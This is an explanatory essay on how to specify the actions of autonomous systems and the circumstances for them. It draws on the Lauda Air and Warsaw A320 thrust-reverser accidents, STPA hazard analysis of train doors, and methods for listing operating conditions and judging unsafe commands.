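# Specifying the actions and circumstances of autonomous decision-making

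## Why the right action depends on the circumstances

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that can take decisions free from direct human control. It is concerned with systems whose behaviour can hurt people, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and robots in the home. Developers must specify the behaviour of such a system in advance, but a list of actions is not enough, because hardly any action is right or wrong in itself. Hard braking is right when a child runs into the road but dangerous on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. A usable requirement therefore states both an action and the circumstances in which the system must, may or must not take it.

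Reverse thrust on an airliner shows why the right action depends on the circumstances, and two thorough accident investigations have examined it. A thrust reverser redirects part of an engine's airflow forwards, which slows the aircraft. Pilots use it just after touchdown or when they abandon a take-off, and it helps most on a wet or icy runway, where the wheels grip poorly. In flight at high power, it can cause a loss of control.

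### Lauda Air 004: reverse thrust in the air

On 26 May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 left Bangkok for Vienna with 213 passengers and ten crew. Fifteen minutes into the flight, at about 24,700 feet and with the engines at climb power, the thrust reverser on the left engine opened. The co-pilot remarked on it, and 29 seconds later the cockpit recording ended as the aircraft broke up, killing everyone on board.

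Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, in its *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), attributed the loss of control to reversed air that disrupted the flow over the left wing and reduced its lift. A Boeing simulation used a lift loss of about 25 per cent, which was enough to roll the aircraft past 90 degrees of bank within five seconds. Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could save the simulated aircraft only if he applied full opposite controls within four to six seconds. The engine's control unit automatically cut the thrust to idle, but an engine needs six to eight seconds to slow down that far. Boeing extrapolated the 25 per cent figure from low-speed wind-tunnel tests and thought the true figure was lower. However, an earlier model with a 10 per cent loss gave the crew enough time to recover, which did not fit the cockpit recording.

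The aviation industry had judged that an aircraft could survive a thrust reverser opening in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 767-300ER* describes more than 100 reports of in-flight reversals before 1991, with no control problems on large transport aircraft. Some DC-8s had reversers that pilots could use in the air, within limits, to descend faster. Boeing had flown a 767 with a reverser open, but only at about 220 knots with the engine idling, because engineers thought low speed was the worst case. The 767's engines were also almost in front of the wing, whereas older types had them lower, so at high speed and high power the reversed air went over the wing. Opening a reverser in the air was therefore an ordinary manoeuvre on some DC-8s but fatal on a 767 at climb power, because of differences in speed, power and engine position that the words "in flight" do not specify.

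The committee never positively identified why the reverser opened, but its tests exposed a weakness in the safeguards. Before a reverser could move, an isolation valve had to let hydraulic pressure into the system, and a directional valve had to steer that pressure towards opening or closing. In flight, a signal from the landing gear normally kept the isolation valve shut. But if sensors detected that a reverser had crept out of its closed position, an "auto-restow" circuit opened the isolation valve regardless of that signal, so that pressure would push the reverser shut again. If a short circuit or debris moved the directional valve to "open" at the wrong moment, the same pressure could drive the reverser open.

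So a device for preventing in-flight deployment could help to cause it. The effect of opening the isolation valve depended on the position of the other valve, and the design assumed that position would be correct. Boeing's redesign separated the two functions and added a dedicated valve for closing.

### Lufthansa 2904: no reverse thrust on the ground

The opposite error happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed as a storm front crossed the airport. The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce a landing aircraft's lift, so they flew about 20 knots faster than usual as a safety margin. But, as the computer scientist Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the aircraft arrives fast, its wings still carry much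 of its weight, and it is hard to stop.

The A320's automatic logic allowed the spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when it registered the aircraft as being on the ground. The spoilers, wing panels that rise to reduce lift and add drag, could deploy only if the shock absorber on each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kilograms or wheel speed exceeded 72 knots on both gears. The reversers required that load on both shock absorbers, regardless of wheel speed. The crew could not override either condition.

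The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), reconstructed the landing second by second. The aircraft was banking right against a crosswind when its right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The bounce gave the crew the false impression that both sides were down. Four seconds later they pulled the reverser levers to full, without effect. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left wheels settled, nine seconds after the right ones and 1,525 metres along the runway. The aircraft ran off the end of the wet runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The training captain, who was in the right-hand seat, and one passenger died.

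The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the logic. The crew had continued with a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots when they could still have gone around. The commission said the design features also affected the crew's actions. The delay still used up runway. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the first touch and the second, and the commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. These figures don't show that braking from the first touch would have stopped the aircraft in time, because wheels that carry little weight brake badly, but earlier braking would at least have made the impact slower.

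### One rule, two errors

The A320 allowed reverse thrust only when the aircraft was on the ground, a sensible protection against the danger that killed the people on Lauda Air 004. (Airbus built the Warsaw aircraft in 1990, before that crash, so the rule was not a response to it.) The problem was how the system determined that the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures this directly, so the designers used weight on both main landing gears. For nine seconds at Warsaw, the aircraft had touched down on only one side and still counted as flying, so a rule meant to prevent deployment in the air delayed braking on the runway. Spoilers reduce lift, which presses the wheels down, but the logic kept them shut until the wheels were already pressed down or spinning fast enough.

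With a looser test that required weight on only one side, the reversers might have started to open about five seconds sooner, when the crew pulled the levers. But then a single faulty switch could have removed the protection in the air. Shifting the threshold mostly exchanges one error for the other, so a designer who shifts it needs to know how bad each error is. The A320's designers evidently did not treat all braking devices alike, since they gave the spoilers a second way to unlock and the reversers none. Better evidence about where the aircraft is reduces both errors at once, because any automatic system acts on its information about its surroundings, which may be wrong.

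The two accidents also show why analysts have to ask both when taking an action is dangerous and when not taking it is dangerous. Some analysts record both answers in a context table, which has one row for each circumstance.

### What counts as a decision

Neither of these aircraft was autonomous. At Warsaw the pilots chose to use reverse thrust, and the automation only allowed or blocked what they had chosen. An autonomous system makes such choices itself. This is the deciding part of its work, which the headings of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge*, an online handbook from the University of York, separate from sensing, understanding and acting.

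In an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, a sensor measures the patient's glucose (sensing), and software classifies the reading as low, normal or high (understanding). The pump then raises the dose, lowers it, stops it or leaves it alone (deciding), and a motor delivers the insulin (acting). Only the choice of dose is a decision. A wrong classification may well lead to a wrong dose, but classification only assesses the patient's state, and the pump could respond to that assessment in several ways.

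The list of choices should include leaving the dose unchanged. Insulin lowers glucose, so an unchanged dose can bring a patient's already falling glucose down to a dangerous level, or leave another patient's glucose too high for hours. A specification that covers only changes of dose would miss both cases. The harm at Warsaw also came from something the aircraft did not do.

The same division shows where the failure occurred in each accident. On the Lauda flight, it was in the machinery that acts. No person or system decided to reverse the thrust, and the cockpit recording gave no sign that the crew had commanded it. No rule about decisions could have prevented the accident, but it shows how important it is to get such a rule right when a machine makes the choice. At Warsaw, there is no sign that the landing gear switches misread the load. The mistake was one of understanding, because "too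 little weight on the left side" was taken to mean "not on the ground", and the rule for the reversers was then applied to that false premise.

A *decision point* is a step in a task at which the system must choose between actions. A *circumstance* is a combination of facts about the system and its surroundings that bears on which action is right. A *decision requirement* is a statement that an action is required, permitted or forbidden in a stated circumstance. An example is "Stop the insulin when glucose is low and falling." The statement "The pump shall be able to stop the insulin" doesn't qualify, because it gives the pump an ability but doesn't specify when to use it.

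### Complete, consistent and correct

A set of requirements can be good in some respects and bad in others. It is *complete* if it specifies what to do in every circumstance in its scope. It is *consistent* if it never both requires and forbids an action in the same circumstance. It is *correct* if the behaviour it requires is right.

Suppose that an aircraft can only be in flight, slowing down after touchdown, or parked at the gate with its engines running. Suppose also that the right behaviour is to open the thrust reversers while slowing down after touchdown and to keep them closed otherwise.

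| Rule set | Complete | Consistent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the reversers. Keep them closed at the gate. | Yes | No | No |
| Open the reversers in flight. | No | Yes | No |
| Keep the reversers closed in flight. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open the reversers after touchdown. Keep them closed in flight and at the gate. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first set has a rule for every circumstance, but its two rules for the gate conflict, and following the set in flight would bring the aircraft down. The second set is consistent but lethal. The third set's rules are correct, but none of them covers the landing. The table has no row for a correct but inconsistent set because no such set can exist. If one rule demands an action and another forbids it in the same circumstance, at least one of them is wrong.

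An engineer can check whether rules are complete and consistent using only the rules and a list of circumstances. Precise notation makes this easier. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the A320's brakes into formal diagrams and found that doing so helps to identify ambiguities and incompleteness. Even careful writers can miss such faults in ordinary prose. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, for example, wrote in its history of the flight that the wheel brakes depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but wrote in its description of the braking system that the 72-knot condition did not apply to them. A reader who knows nothing about aircraft can see that these statements contradict each other, but finding out which is true requires knowledge of the brakes.

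Correctness is harder because the evidence for it lies outside the text. The A320's rule released the reversers when there was weight on both sides and otherwise kept them locked. The rule was complete and consistent, and proofreading it would not have revealed the problem that arose in the landing at Warsaw. Engineers also don't decide alone what counts as right. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they take the criteria for acceptable risk from legal and ethical work done elsewhere.

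### What the human operator used to supply

Aircraft designers could leave a great deal unspecified because there was a trained pilot in the cockpit. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of someone driving from York to London, who starts with a goal that is not fully defined and "fills in" the details on the way. When a machine takes over the drive, it has to decide those details without the driver's grasp of context and meaning. The article treats this as the most fundamental challenge in assuring the safety of autonomous systems.

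Makers of autonomous systems therefore have to specify many things that nobody used to write down. A human driver needs no rule for a police officer who waves traffic through a red light, or for a ball that rolls into the road with no child yet in sight. An autonomous car needs either a rule for each case or a more general rule that gives the right answer in both. After the Warsaw accident, the commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency use of spoilers and reversers independent of the automatic criteria, which would in effect let the pilots decide in unusual cases. A system with no pilot lacks that option, so its makers must describe the unusual cases themselves, or at least specify what the system should do when it meets one.

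The human judgement that an autonomous system replaces is fallible. The pilots at Warsaw had a display of the wind and did not act on it. The crew of Lauda Air 004 discussed a warning light for four and a half minutes, consulted their handbook and found no action to take, because nobody had known how dangerous a thrust reverser deployment would be at that stage of the flight. People sometimes fill in the details of a decision badly, but they do it without anyone having to specify how. An autonomous system's designers have to specify how the system will fill them in.

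Guidance on how to do this work has come late. The *Body of Knowledge* was an attempt to collect practical advice on assuring robots and autonomous systems. According to the University of York's *Body of Knowledge guidance available*, it covers 67 areas in four sections, from defining the required behaviour to gaining approval for operation. An index accompanying its July 2019 structure lists guidance on defining the requirements for sensing and understanding. For deciding, it lists guidance on checking a system's decisions against their requirements, but none on defining those requirements. Two neighbouring entries, *2.2.1.4 Defining acting requirements* and *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, which concerns how a system's decisions can depart from the required behaviour, contain only a heading and the words "To be determined".

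York's later work partly fills the gap. The SACE guidance, first published in 2022, makes the analysis of a system's decisions a separate activity. It comes after the activities that define the operating context and the system's interactions with its environment, so the circumstances are known before anyone judges a decision.

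## Listing the actions and the circumstances

Before anyone can judge a system's decisions, the developers need a list of them and the circumstances in which they arise. In the July 2026 version of the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues build that list from three descriptions of the system's work.

The list of actions covers the system's *autonomous capabilities*, the tasks it performs without a person. These are often only part of what the machine does. An office delivery robot, for example, may drive itself but rely on a person to load the packages. Its developers then don't need rules for loading, though they may still need a rule for what the robot should do when it is badly loaded.

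The second description is the *operating domain*, the declared conditions in which the developers intend the system to decide for itself. It sets out their assumptions about when, where and in what conditions the system will work. If they leave something out, the system may encounter it in service without anyone having analysed what could happen.

The third covers the *operating scenarios*. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot in a corridor that staff also use. A scenario links scenes into a sequence of events, such as the robot and a staff member approaching a right-angled corner from opposite directions. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for a place as open as a city street. They recommend that people with varied experience review the list, and that developers run simulations and compare the list with records from systems already in use.

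### Finding the decision points

The developers then define the start and end of each scenario and list the steps in between. They mark the *understanding points*, where the system needs a fact about its surroundings, and the *decision points*, where it has to choose. They phrase each needed fact as a yes-or-no question. Finally, they note which steps bring the system into contact with something in the operating domain.

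A delivery might start when someone requests it and end when the robot reaches the right desk. On the way, the robot must repeatedly check whether an obstacle is in its planned path. If there is one, the robot has reached a decision point, because it could respond in several ways.

Yes-or-no questions keep the breakdown simple, but they lose information. If the question is whether there is an obstacle, "yes" covers both a cardboard box and a toddler. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones. A developer who uses only yes-or-no questions therefore needs to ask at least one more, about whether the obstacle is a person, and probably another about whether that person is a child.

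### Listing the options

For the robot that meets an object, Hawkins and colleagues list four options:

1. continue on the same path at the same speed;
2. continue on the same path more slowly;
3. change path to avoid the object;
4. stop and wait.

Developers first have to work out and list what happens when the system receives no new command, because the result differs between systems. A moving robot keeps moving, an insulin pump keeps delivering the same dose, and a train door controller leaves the doors as they are.

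Analysts sometimes forget to include inaction. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) describes an example from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The tree, for a proposed air traffic control procedure, included a controller incorrectly checking the speed difference between two aircraft but omitted the controller never checking it.

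Thomas works with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as failures of control. Its users consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, or give one that causes harm. It may give the right command too early, too late or out of order. Or it may stop the command too soon or continue it for too long.

Thomas's main example is an automatic controller for train doors, which he gives four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. A list with only "open" and "close" would leave out the commands that halt a door halfway. An "open" command that comes late in an emergency leaves passengers trapped, and a "close" command that stops too soon leaves a gap.

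The robot's list of actions also leaves out reversing, calling for help and sounding a warning, although a sample requirement elsewhere in the SACE guidance is for a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is present. If it can't sound a warning, a robot in a corridor too narrow for overtaking can only trail behind someone who doesn't know it is there.

Sometimes a missing option leaves only bad choices. Thomas asks what the door controller should do if fire breaks out while the train is moving. Passengers may fall out if the doors open, but they are stuck with the fire until the train stops if the doors stay shut. No rule for the doors can avoid both harms. Thomas suggests looking beyond the door controller, for example by giving passengers a way through to the next car. Keeping the doors shut then becomes acceptable, and Thomas records the exit as an assumption in the table of circumstances.

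An option can also be missing because the decision point comes too late. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car at the entrance to a roundabout can either enter or stop and wait. If a cyclist is coming round and another car is close behind, entering could kill the cyclist and a sudden stop could cause a rear-end collision. An earlier decision point would add the option of slowing down gradually. When every option in some circumstance looks bad, developers should check whether the system could have acted earlier or needs an ability it lacks. They should do this before writing a rule that picks the lesser harm.

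### Finding the facts that matter

An analyst could keep adding facts to a circumstance indefinitely. Two obvious starting points are the accidents the developers want to prevent and the features of the place where the system will work.

Thomas starts from the hazards. A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can develop into an accident, and he names three for the train doors:

- the doors close on a person in the doorway;
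- the doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform;
- passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

The variables come from the wording of these hazards. The controller needs information on whether someone is in the doorway, whether the train is aligned with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Each of these must appear in its *process model*, its internal representation of the train and the surroundings. Nobody can design a controller to avoid closing the doors on people if it has no information about the doorway.

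Thomas also writes a hazardous control action formally as (*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*), where *S* is the controller, *T* is whether it provides the command, *CA* is the command and *C* is the context, his word for a circumstance. A context is a set of conditions that each assign one value to a different variable. For example, *S* may be the door controller, *T* "provided", *CA* "open" and *C* "the train is moving".

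Software can generate every possible combination from the hazards, the controllers, their commands and the values of each variable. Engineers then delete the harmless ones. Thomas calls this a trimming exercise because the team only has to remove combinations.

That is true only if the hazards lead to every variable that matters, and Thomas's own example shows how easily one could be missed. He doesn't mention the train's motion in any of his three hazards, but he includes it as a variable anyway, presumably because he knew how trains operate. He treats opening the doors of a moving train as a case of the second hazard. But a train rolling slowly through a station can be briefly aligned with the platform, and someone who took the variables strictly from the wording of the hazards would miss that case.

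The variables also depend on which outcomes the developers count as hazards. Doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop are not hazardous in Thomas's analysis, because stranding passengers at their station is not one of his three hazards. He notes that the answer would change if the analysis covered inconvenience. A hazard can also be worded too vaguely to yield the right variables, as "in flight" was for the thrust reverser on Lauda Air 004.

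The alternative is to work through a *taxonomy*, an organised list of the features that a domain may contain. Hawkins and colleagues describe one for self-driving cars that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, compiled from more than 50 sources. It comes with sample domains for functions such as automated motorway driving. The international standard ISO 34503 is another taxonomy for automated driving. The advantage is that the analyst doesn't need to have imagined the accident already. An entry for road surfaces can prompt a question about ice even if nobody has thought of a crash on ice.

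A taxonomy gives little help in deciding what to leave out, however, and specialists disagree on what the description of a domain should contain. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collect six definitions of the car industry's term "operational design domain". One covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, while another covers only the area in which it can operate safely. Some writers also include limits on the vehicle's behaviour in the domain. Osborne and Hawkins object that such limits are requirements, and that it is clearer to describe the surroundings first, then state what the system must do in them.

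A test of relevance would help shorten the list. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, considers a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. If people want to cross, the car must slow down whatever their shirt colour or exact number. Their number does matter if the car also has to save time, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. Relevance therefore depends on the system's goals. Rakow counts a combination of facts as relevant if omitting any one of them would make the system perform worse.

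This test works well for removing items, but it can't find missing ones, because Rakow assumes that the designers already have a model of the world and have decided what the system can hold beliefs about. It makes sense to use both starting points. Developers can derive variables from the hazards, then go through a taxonomy and check whether each entry could make any action on their list harmful. If one could, they have found either a missing variable or a missing hazard.

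### Choosing the level of detail

Even a relevant feature is of little use if it is described at the wrong level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, which needs separate entries for "children" and "adults" because "people" doesn't capture differences that affect safety. In their other example, an office robot's domain may include "doors", but the description also has to include the material, because some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect a translucent door. Someone who knows the building but not the sensors could easily overlook the material.

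Osborne and Hawkins advise against describing everything. For each person, that would mean recording height, body type, age, the colours of clothing and any headgear, and for each piece of furniture, its dimensions, colour, texture and opacity. Most of this detail would have no effect on safety, and the developers might build costly abilities that the system doesn't need.

They prefer to start with a rough description and add detail only when the safety analysis requires it. Their first description of an office contains only moving objects, which are living or mechanical, and static ones, such as furniture, walls and doors. They tried this on delivery robots under development at York. At first the domain consisted of rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, with the stairs and toilets out of bounds. The safety analysis then showed that the sensors might have difficulty with certain static objects.

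The team tested the robot's sensors in a laboratory on three awkward objects: a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container. They varied the brightness, colour temperature and angle of the light, and also tested in complete darkness. No sensor could detect all three objects in all lighting conditions. The category "static object" was therefore too coarse, and the team had to include lighting in the circumstances.

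In other cases, a taxonomy offers more detail than the analysis needs. Rain and a spilt drink, for example, matter to a robot because they can make the floor slippery or obscure a lens. One variable for grip and another for visibility can then replace a list of causes.

The weakness of starting rough is that it relies on someone noticing missing details. The University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards* warns that some subtle interactions may appear only in a fine-grained analysis. If nobody suspects that a door might be made of glass, the analysis may never include the door's material. Osborne and Hawkins also acknowledge that they have demonstrated their approach in only one application.

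### The number of circumstances

Describing circumstances in more detail takes much more work because each added variable multiplies their number. Ten variables with three possible values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, circumstances. An analyst who judged one a minute for 40 hours a week would need almost 25 weeks to cover a single action. Covering the robot's four options would take 236,196 judgements and nearly two years.

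Each refinement multiplies the number of circumstances. If one of the ten variables takes the values "nobody", "one person" and "several people", and the developers split "one person" into "one adult" and "one child", the 59,049 circumstances become 78,732. Even yes-or-no facts produce many combinations. Osborne and Hawkins list twelve complications for a robot that follows a planned path, among them bad light, a blind corner, a forbidden zone and a flat battery. If each could be present or absent independently of the others, that one scenario would have 4,096 combinations.

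Developers can immediately rule out impossible combinations, such as snow on a hot day. They have three main ways to reduce the number further, but each can cause them to overlook a danger.

**Merging rows.** If a variable makes no difference in some circumstances, one row can cover all its values. Thomas does this in his table for withholding the "open" command. Four variables (motion, emergency, position and doorway) with two values each give sixteen circumstances, but his table has five rows. One row covers all eight circumstances in which the train is moving, because withholding the command is never hazardous then.

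But "doesn't matter" is itself a judgement, and it can hide a difficult one. Thomas treats a prompt "open" command as safe in an emergency wherever the train has stopped. Yet his second hazard is that the doors open away from a platform, and his third is that people can't get out. If a burning train stops between stations, one of these hazards will occur whatever the controller does. Thomas evidently gives priority to letting people out, which is right for most fires, but the merged row doesn't show that he made a choice. The row also covers the case in which passengers would step down into the path of another train.

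Software testers often use a shortcut called *pairwise combination*. They choose a small set of rows in which every value of each variable appears at least once with every value of each other variable, rather than examining every full combination. Ten variables with three values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 combinations to cover. A single row covers 45 of them, and fewer than twenty well-chosen rows can cover them all.

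The saving is enormous, but the method can miss a danger that needs three conditions together. The train doors provide an example. Thomas's table for giving the "open" command uses three variables, so with two values each there are eight circumstances. These four rows contain every pair of values, with Thomas's judgement in the last column:

| Train | Emergency | Aligned with platform | Is it hazardous to open the doors? |
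|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | No | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | No | No |

This table omits the case where the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency, in which Thomas rates opening the doors as hazardous. Without that case, it looks as though the doors may open whenever the train has stopped. A different choice of four rows would have included it, but an analyst can't know in advance which rows to choose.

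The problem gets worse with more variables. Ten variables with three values each have 3,240 combinations of three values, and twenty rows can contain at most 2,400 of them, so at least a quarter never appear. Osborne and Hawkins found a danger that required three conditions at once. Their robot could become effectively blind if its surroundings were dark and both the lighting and its infrared camera had failed. Pairwise combination is a reasonable way to choose a first sample, but it can't show that the remaining circumstances are safe.

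**Narrowing the domain.** If the developers fix two of the ten variables, for instance by restricting a vehicle to motorways and daylight, the 59,049 circumstances fall to 6,561. York's delivery robots could ignore the inside of a stairwell because stairs were out of bounds. Such restrictions make the system less useful, and they don't always hold. A robot that loses track of its position may still arrive at the top of the stairs, so its developers also need to specify what it does when it leaves its operating domain.

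Narrowing the domain is the most transparent of the three methods because the declared limits state which conditions are excluded, so a reviewer can question them. Merging rows can be almost as transparent if the analyst records why the omitted variable doesn't matter.

### Encounters that are not part of the task

None of these techniques helps with anything missing from the list. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, describe how a team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem with a robot waiter. The team broke the waiter's job into tasks, then applied standard *guide words* (short prompts for ways a function can go wrong) to the elements of the robot's design.

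The guide words worked well for finding errors inside the robot, but the only external features they brought up were part of the waiter's job. The team realised that they couldn't judge how serious a fault was without knowing what the robot might run into. A robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that guide words look so complete that a manufacturer may believe its hazard assessment is complete too.

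They therefore separate *mission tasks*, which the robot needs for its job, from *non-mission tasks*, which it needs to cope with everything else without causing harm. A waiter's mission includes customers and drinks, but a café may well contain things outside that mission, such as a dropped coat or a dog under a table. The team came to suspect that non-mission tasks might make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot has to do.

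This also explains why Thomas's train doors are a fairly easy case. Dogramadzi and colleagues point out that driverless railways either keep unrelated things away from the machine or leave them to human supervisors. A robot in a café has neither protection, so considering only the hazards of its job is unlikely to identify all the variables.

Their remedy is to survey the surroundings before analysing the robot's internal faults. They sort everything the robot might perceive into three groups:

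- features of the environment, such as floor surfaces, terrain and temperature;
- obstacles and simple objects, classified by shape as points, lines, surfaces or volumes;
- agents, which move with a purpose and may be automatic machines, autonomous systems, animals or people.

Classifying objects by shape avoids an endless list of particular things, and the categories cover every object because every object has some shape. But analysts still have to think of the particular objects in each category, such as a glass door under "surface obstacle". Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the choice of categories is partly arbitrary.

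It is hard to say how many relevant factors such lists miss, because nobody has a complete list for an open environment to compare them with. There is better evidence about the kinds of factor they miss. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in other teams' published work. The RobuWalker, a robot that helps people to stand up and walk, can cross a room by itself to reach a seated user, but its published hazard analysis included no hazards from things in the room unrelated to its task. An analysis of a therapeutic robot for disabled children had a similar omission.

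Thomas reports that applying STPA to spacecraft, air transport and missile defence uncovered safety requirements that nobody had considered during normal development. This suggests that ordinary lists miss important things, but Thomas was developing the method, and the finding doesn't show how much STPA itself misses.

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues made a more independent comparison in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, but they measured something else. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The cases were self-driving haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant. Each group spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods, including STPA and a simple guided discussion of hazards. The methods produced similar information, and the researchers concluded that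 none was effective enough alone.

The average ratings for effectiveness ranged only from 3.70 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. They measure participants' opinions of the methods and don't show what was left out, and the researchers had no follow-up surveys from the haul truck workshop. The participants were few and had little time, so the ranking means little. Their comments are more useful. They found the guided discussion easiest to use, but some said it depended on people who knew the system's history, which makes it hard to apply to a new system. Autonomous systems are often new, so their developers have good reason to combine such a discussion with a method that doesn't rely on memory, such as deriving variables from hazards or surveying the surroundings.

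## Judging each action in each circumstance

Once the developers have listed the actions and circumstances, someone has to decide which pairings are dangerous. STPA, the method that Thomas applied to train doors, sets out how to do this. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Traditional methods mostly look for parts that can break, but Leveson also looks for commands that do harm while every part works as designed, as happened at Warsaw.

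In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a problem on Washington state's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, so nobody could drive the cars off in port, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. No device had malfunctioned, but the designers hadn't distinguished a theft, when disabling the car was right, from a ferry crossing, when it was wrong.

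An analyst who uses STPA starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of which controllers give which commands and what information they get back. Next, the analyst judges the commands, and finally looks for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe one. Leveson and Thomas call a command unsafe if, "in a particular context and worst-case environment", it will lead to a hazard.

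STPA analysts judge each action by its worst case. Suppose an aircraft's automatic brakes engage during take-off. An alert crew might switch them off in time, but the analyst still records the braking as unsafe because another crew might not. Backup systems don't change this judgement, since they can fail or be unsuited to the situation. A "yes" in an STPA table therefore means that designers should prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't indicate how often the behaviour would end in an accident.

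As the train door example showed, a command can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful, mistimed or wrong in duration. For commands that carry a quantity, such as how hard to brake, Leveson and Thomas count a wrong amount or direction as a kind of harmful command. They describe the four categories as provably complete. That claim calls for some caution, because early users of STPA had no category for a command that lasts too long. Thomas reports in his 2013 doctoral thesis that this category was added only in 2011, after his own procedure revealed cases that nobody had found before. The categories now seem to cover the logical possibilities, since a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But an analyst who uses all four categories can still overlook some of the circumstances in which a command would be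 unsafe.

### The train doors in full

*Generating Formal Model-Based Safety Requirements for Complex, Software- and Human-Intensive Systems* (Thomas and Leveson, 2012) describes earlier uses of STPA as ad hoc. To remedy this, Thomas wrote every hazardous action in the four-part form (*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*). The analyst then considers both giving and withholding the command in each circumstance.

The hazards are that the train doors close on a person, that they open away from a platform, and that people can't get out in an emergency. Thomas uses five rows to cover giving the "open" command in all eight combinations of motion, emergency and alignment.

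| Train | Emergency | Aligned with platform | Is it hazardous to open the doors? | Is it hazardous to open them too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No |

Thomas also includes a column for opening the doors too early, but its answers match those for opening them at all. The column for opening them too late adds information only when the train has stopped in an emergency. The doors should then open, but passengers may die if they open a minute late.

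When assessing the effect of withholding the command, Thomas adds a variable for whether someone is in the doorway, because doors closing on a person need to open again.

| Train | Emergency | Aligned with platform | Person in doorway | Is it hazardous not to open the doors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | No |
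| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | No |

The rows, from top to bottom, cover one, one, two, four and eight of the sixteen circumstances. Both tables are needed. A controller that never opened the doors would satisfy the table for opening, but it would trap its passengers in a fire.

### From judgements to requirements

Thomas turns the two tables into requirements with three statements, each of which is either true or false for a given command and circumstance:

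- **HP**: a hazard results if the controller provides the command.
- **HNP**: a hazard results if the controller does not provide it.
- **R**: the controller is required to provide it.

Three conditions connect them. The arrow means "if … then" and the sign ¬ means "not".

1. HP ⇒ ¬R. If giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it.
2. HNP ⇒ R. If withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must give it.
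3. HP ⇒ ¬HNP. Giving and withholding the command must not both be hazardous.

The last condition doesn't include R, so an analyst can check it before anyone writes a requirement. If this condition fails, no requirement can satisfy the other two.

The table for opening has no column for the doorway, so its answers apply whether or not someone is standing there. With that assumption, the two tables together settle all but one of the sixteen circumstances.

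| Circumstance | How many of the 16 | HP | HNP | Opening the doors is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 8 | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Stopped, emergency | 4 | No | Yes | Required |
| Stopped, no emergency, not aligned | 2 | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Stopped, no emergency, aligned, person in doorway | 1 | No | Yes | Required |
| Stopped, no emergency, aligned, doorway clear | 1 | No | No | Left open |

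An engineer can now write the requirements almost mechanically. The controller must not open the doors while the train is moving, or when it has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. It must open them when the train has stopped in an emergency, and when they are closing on someone at a platform. The column for lateness adds a time limit to the emergency rule. Thomas writes the limit as "X seconds" because the table shows that a limit is needed but not how long it should be.

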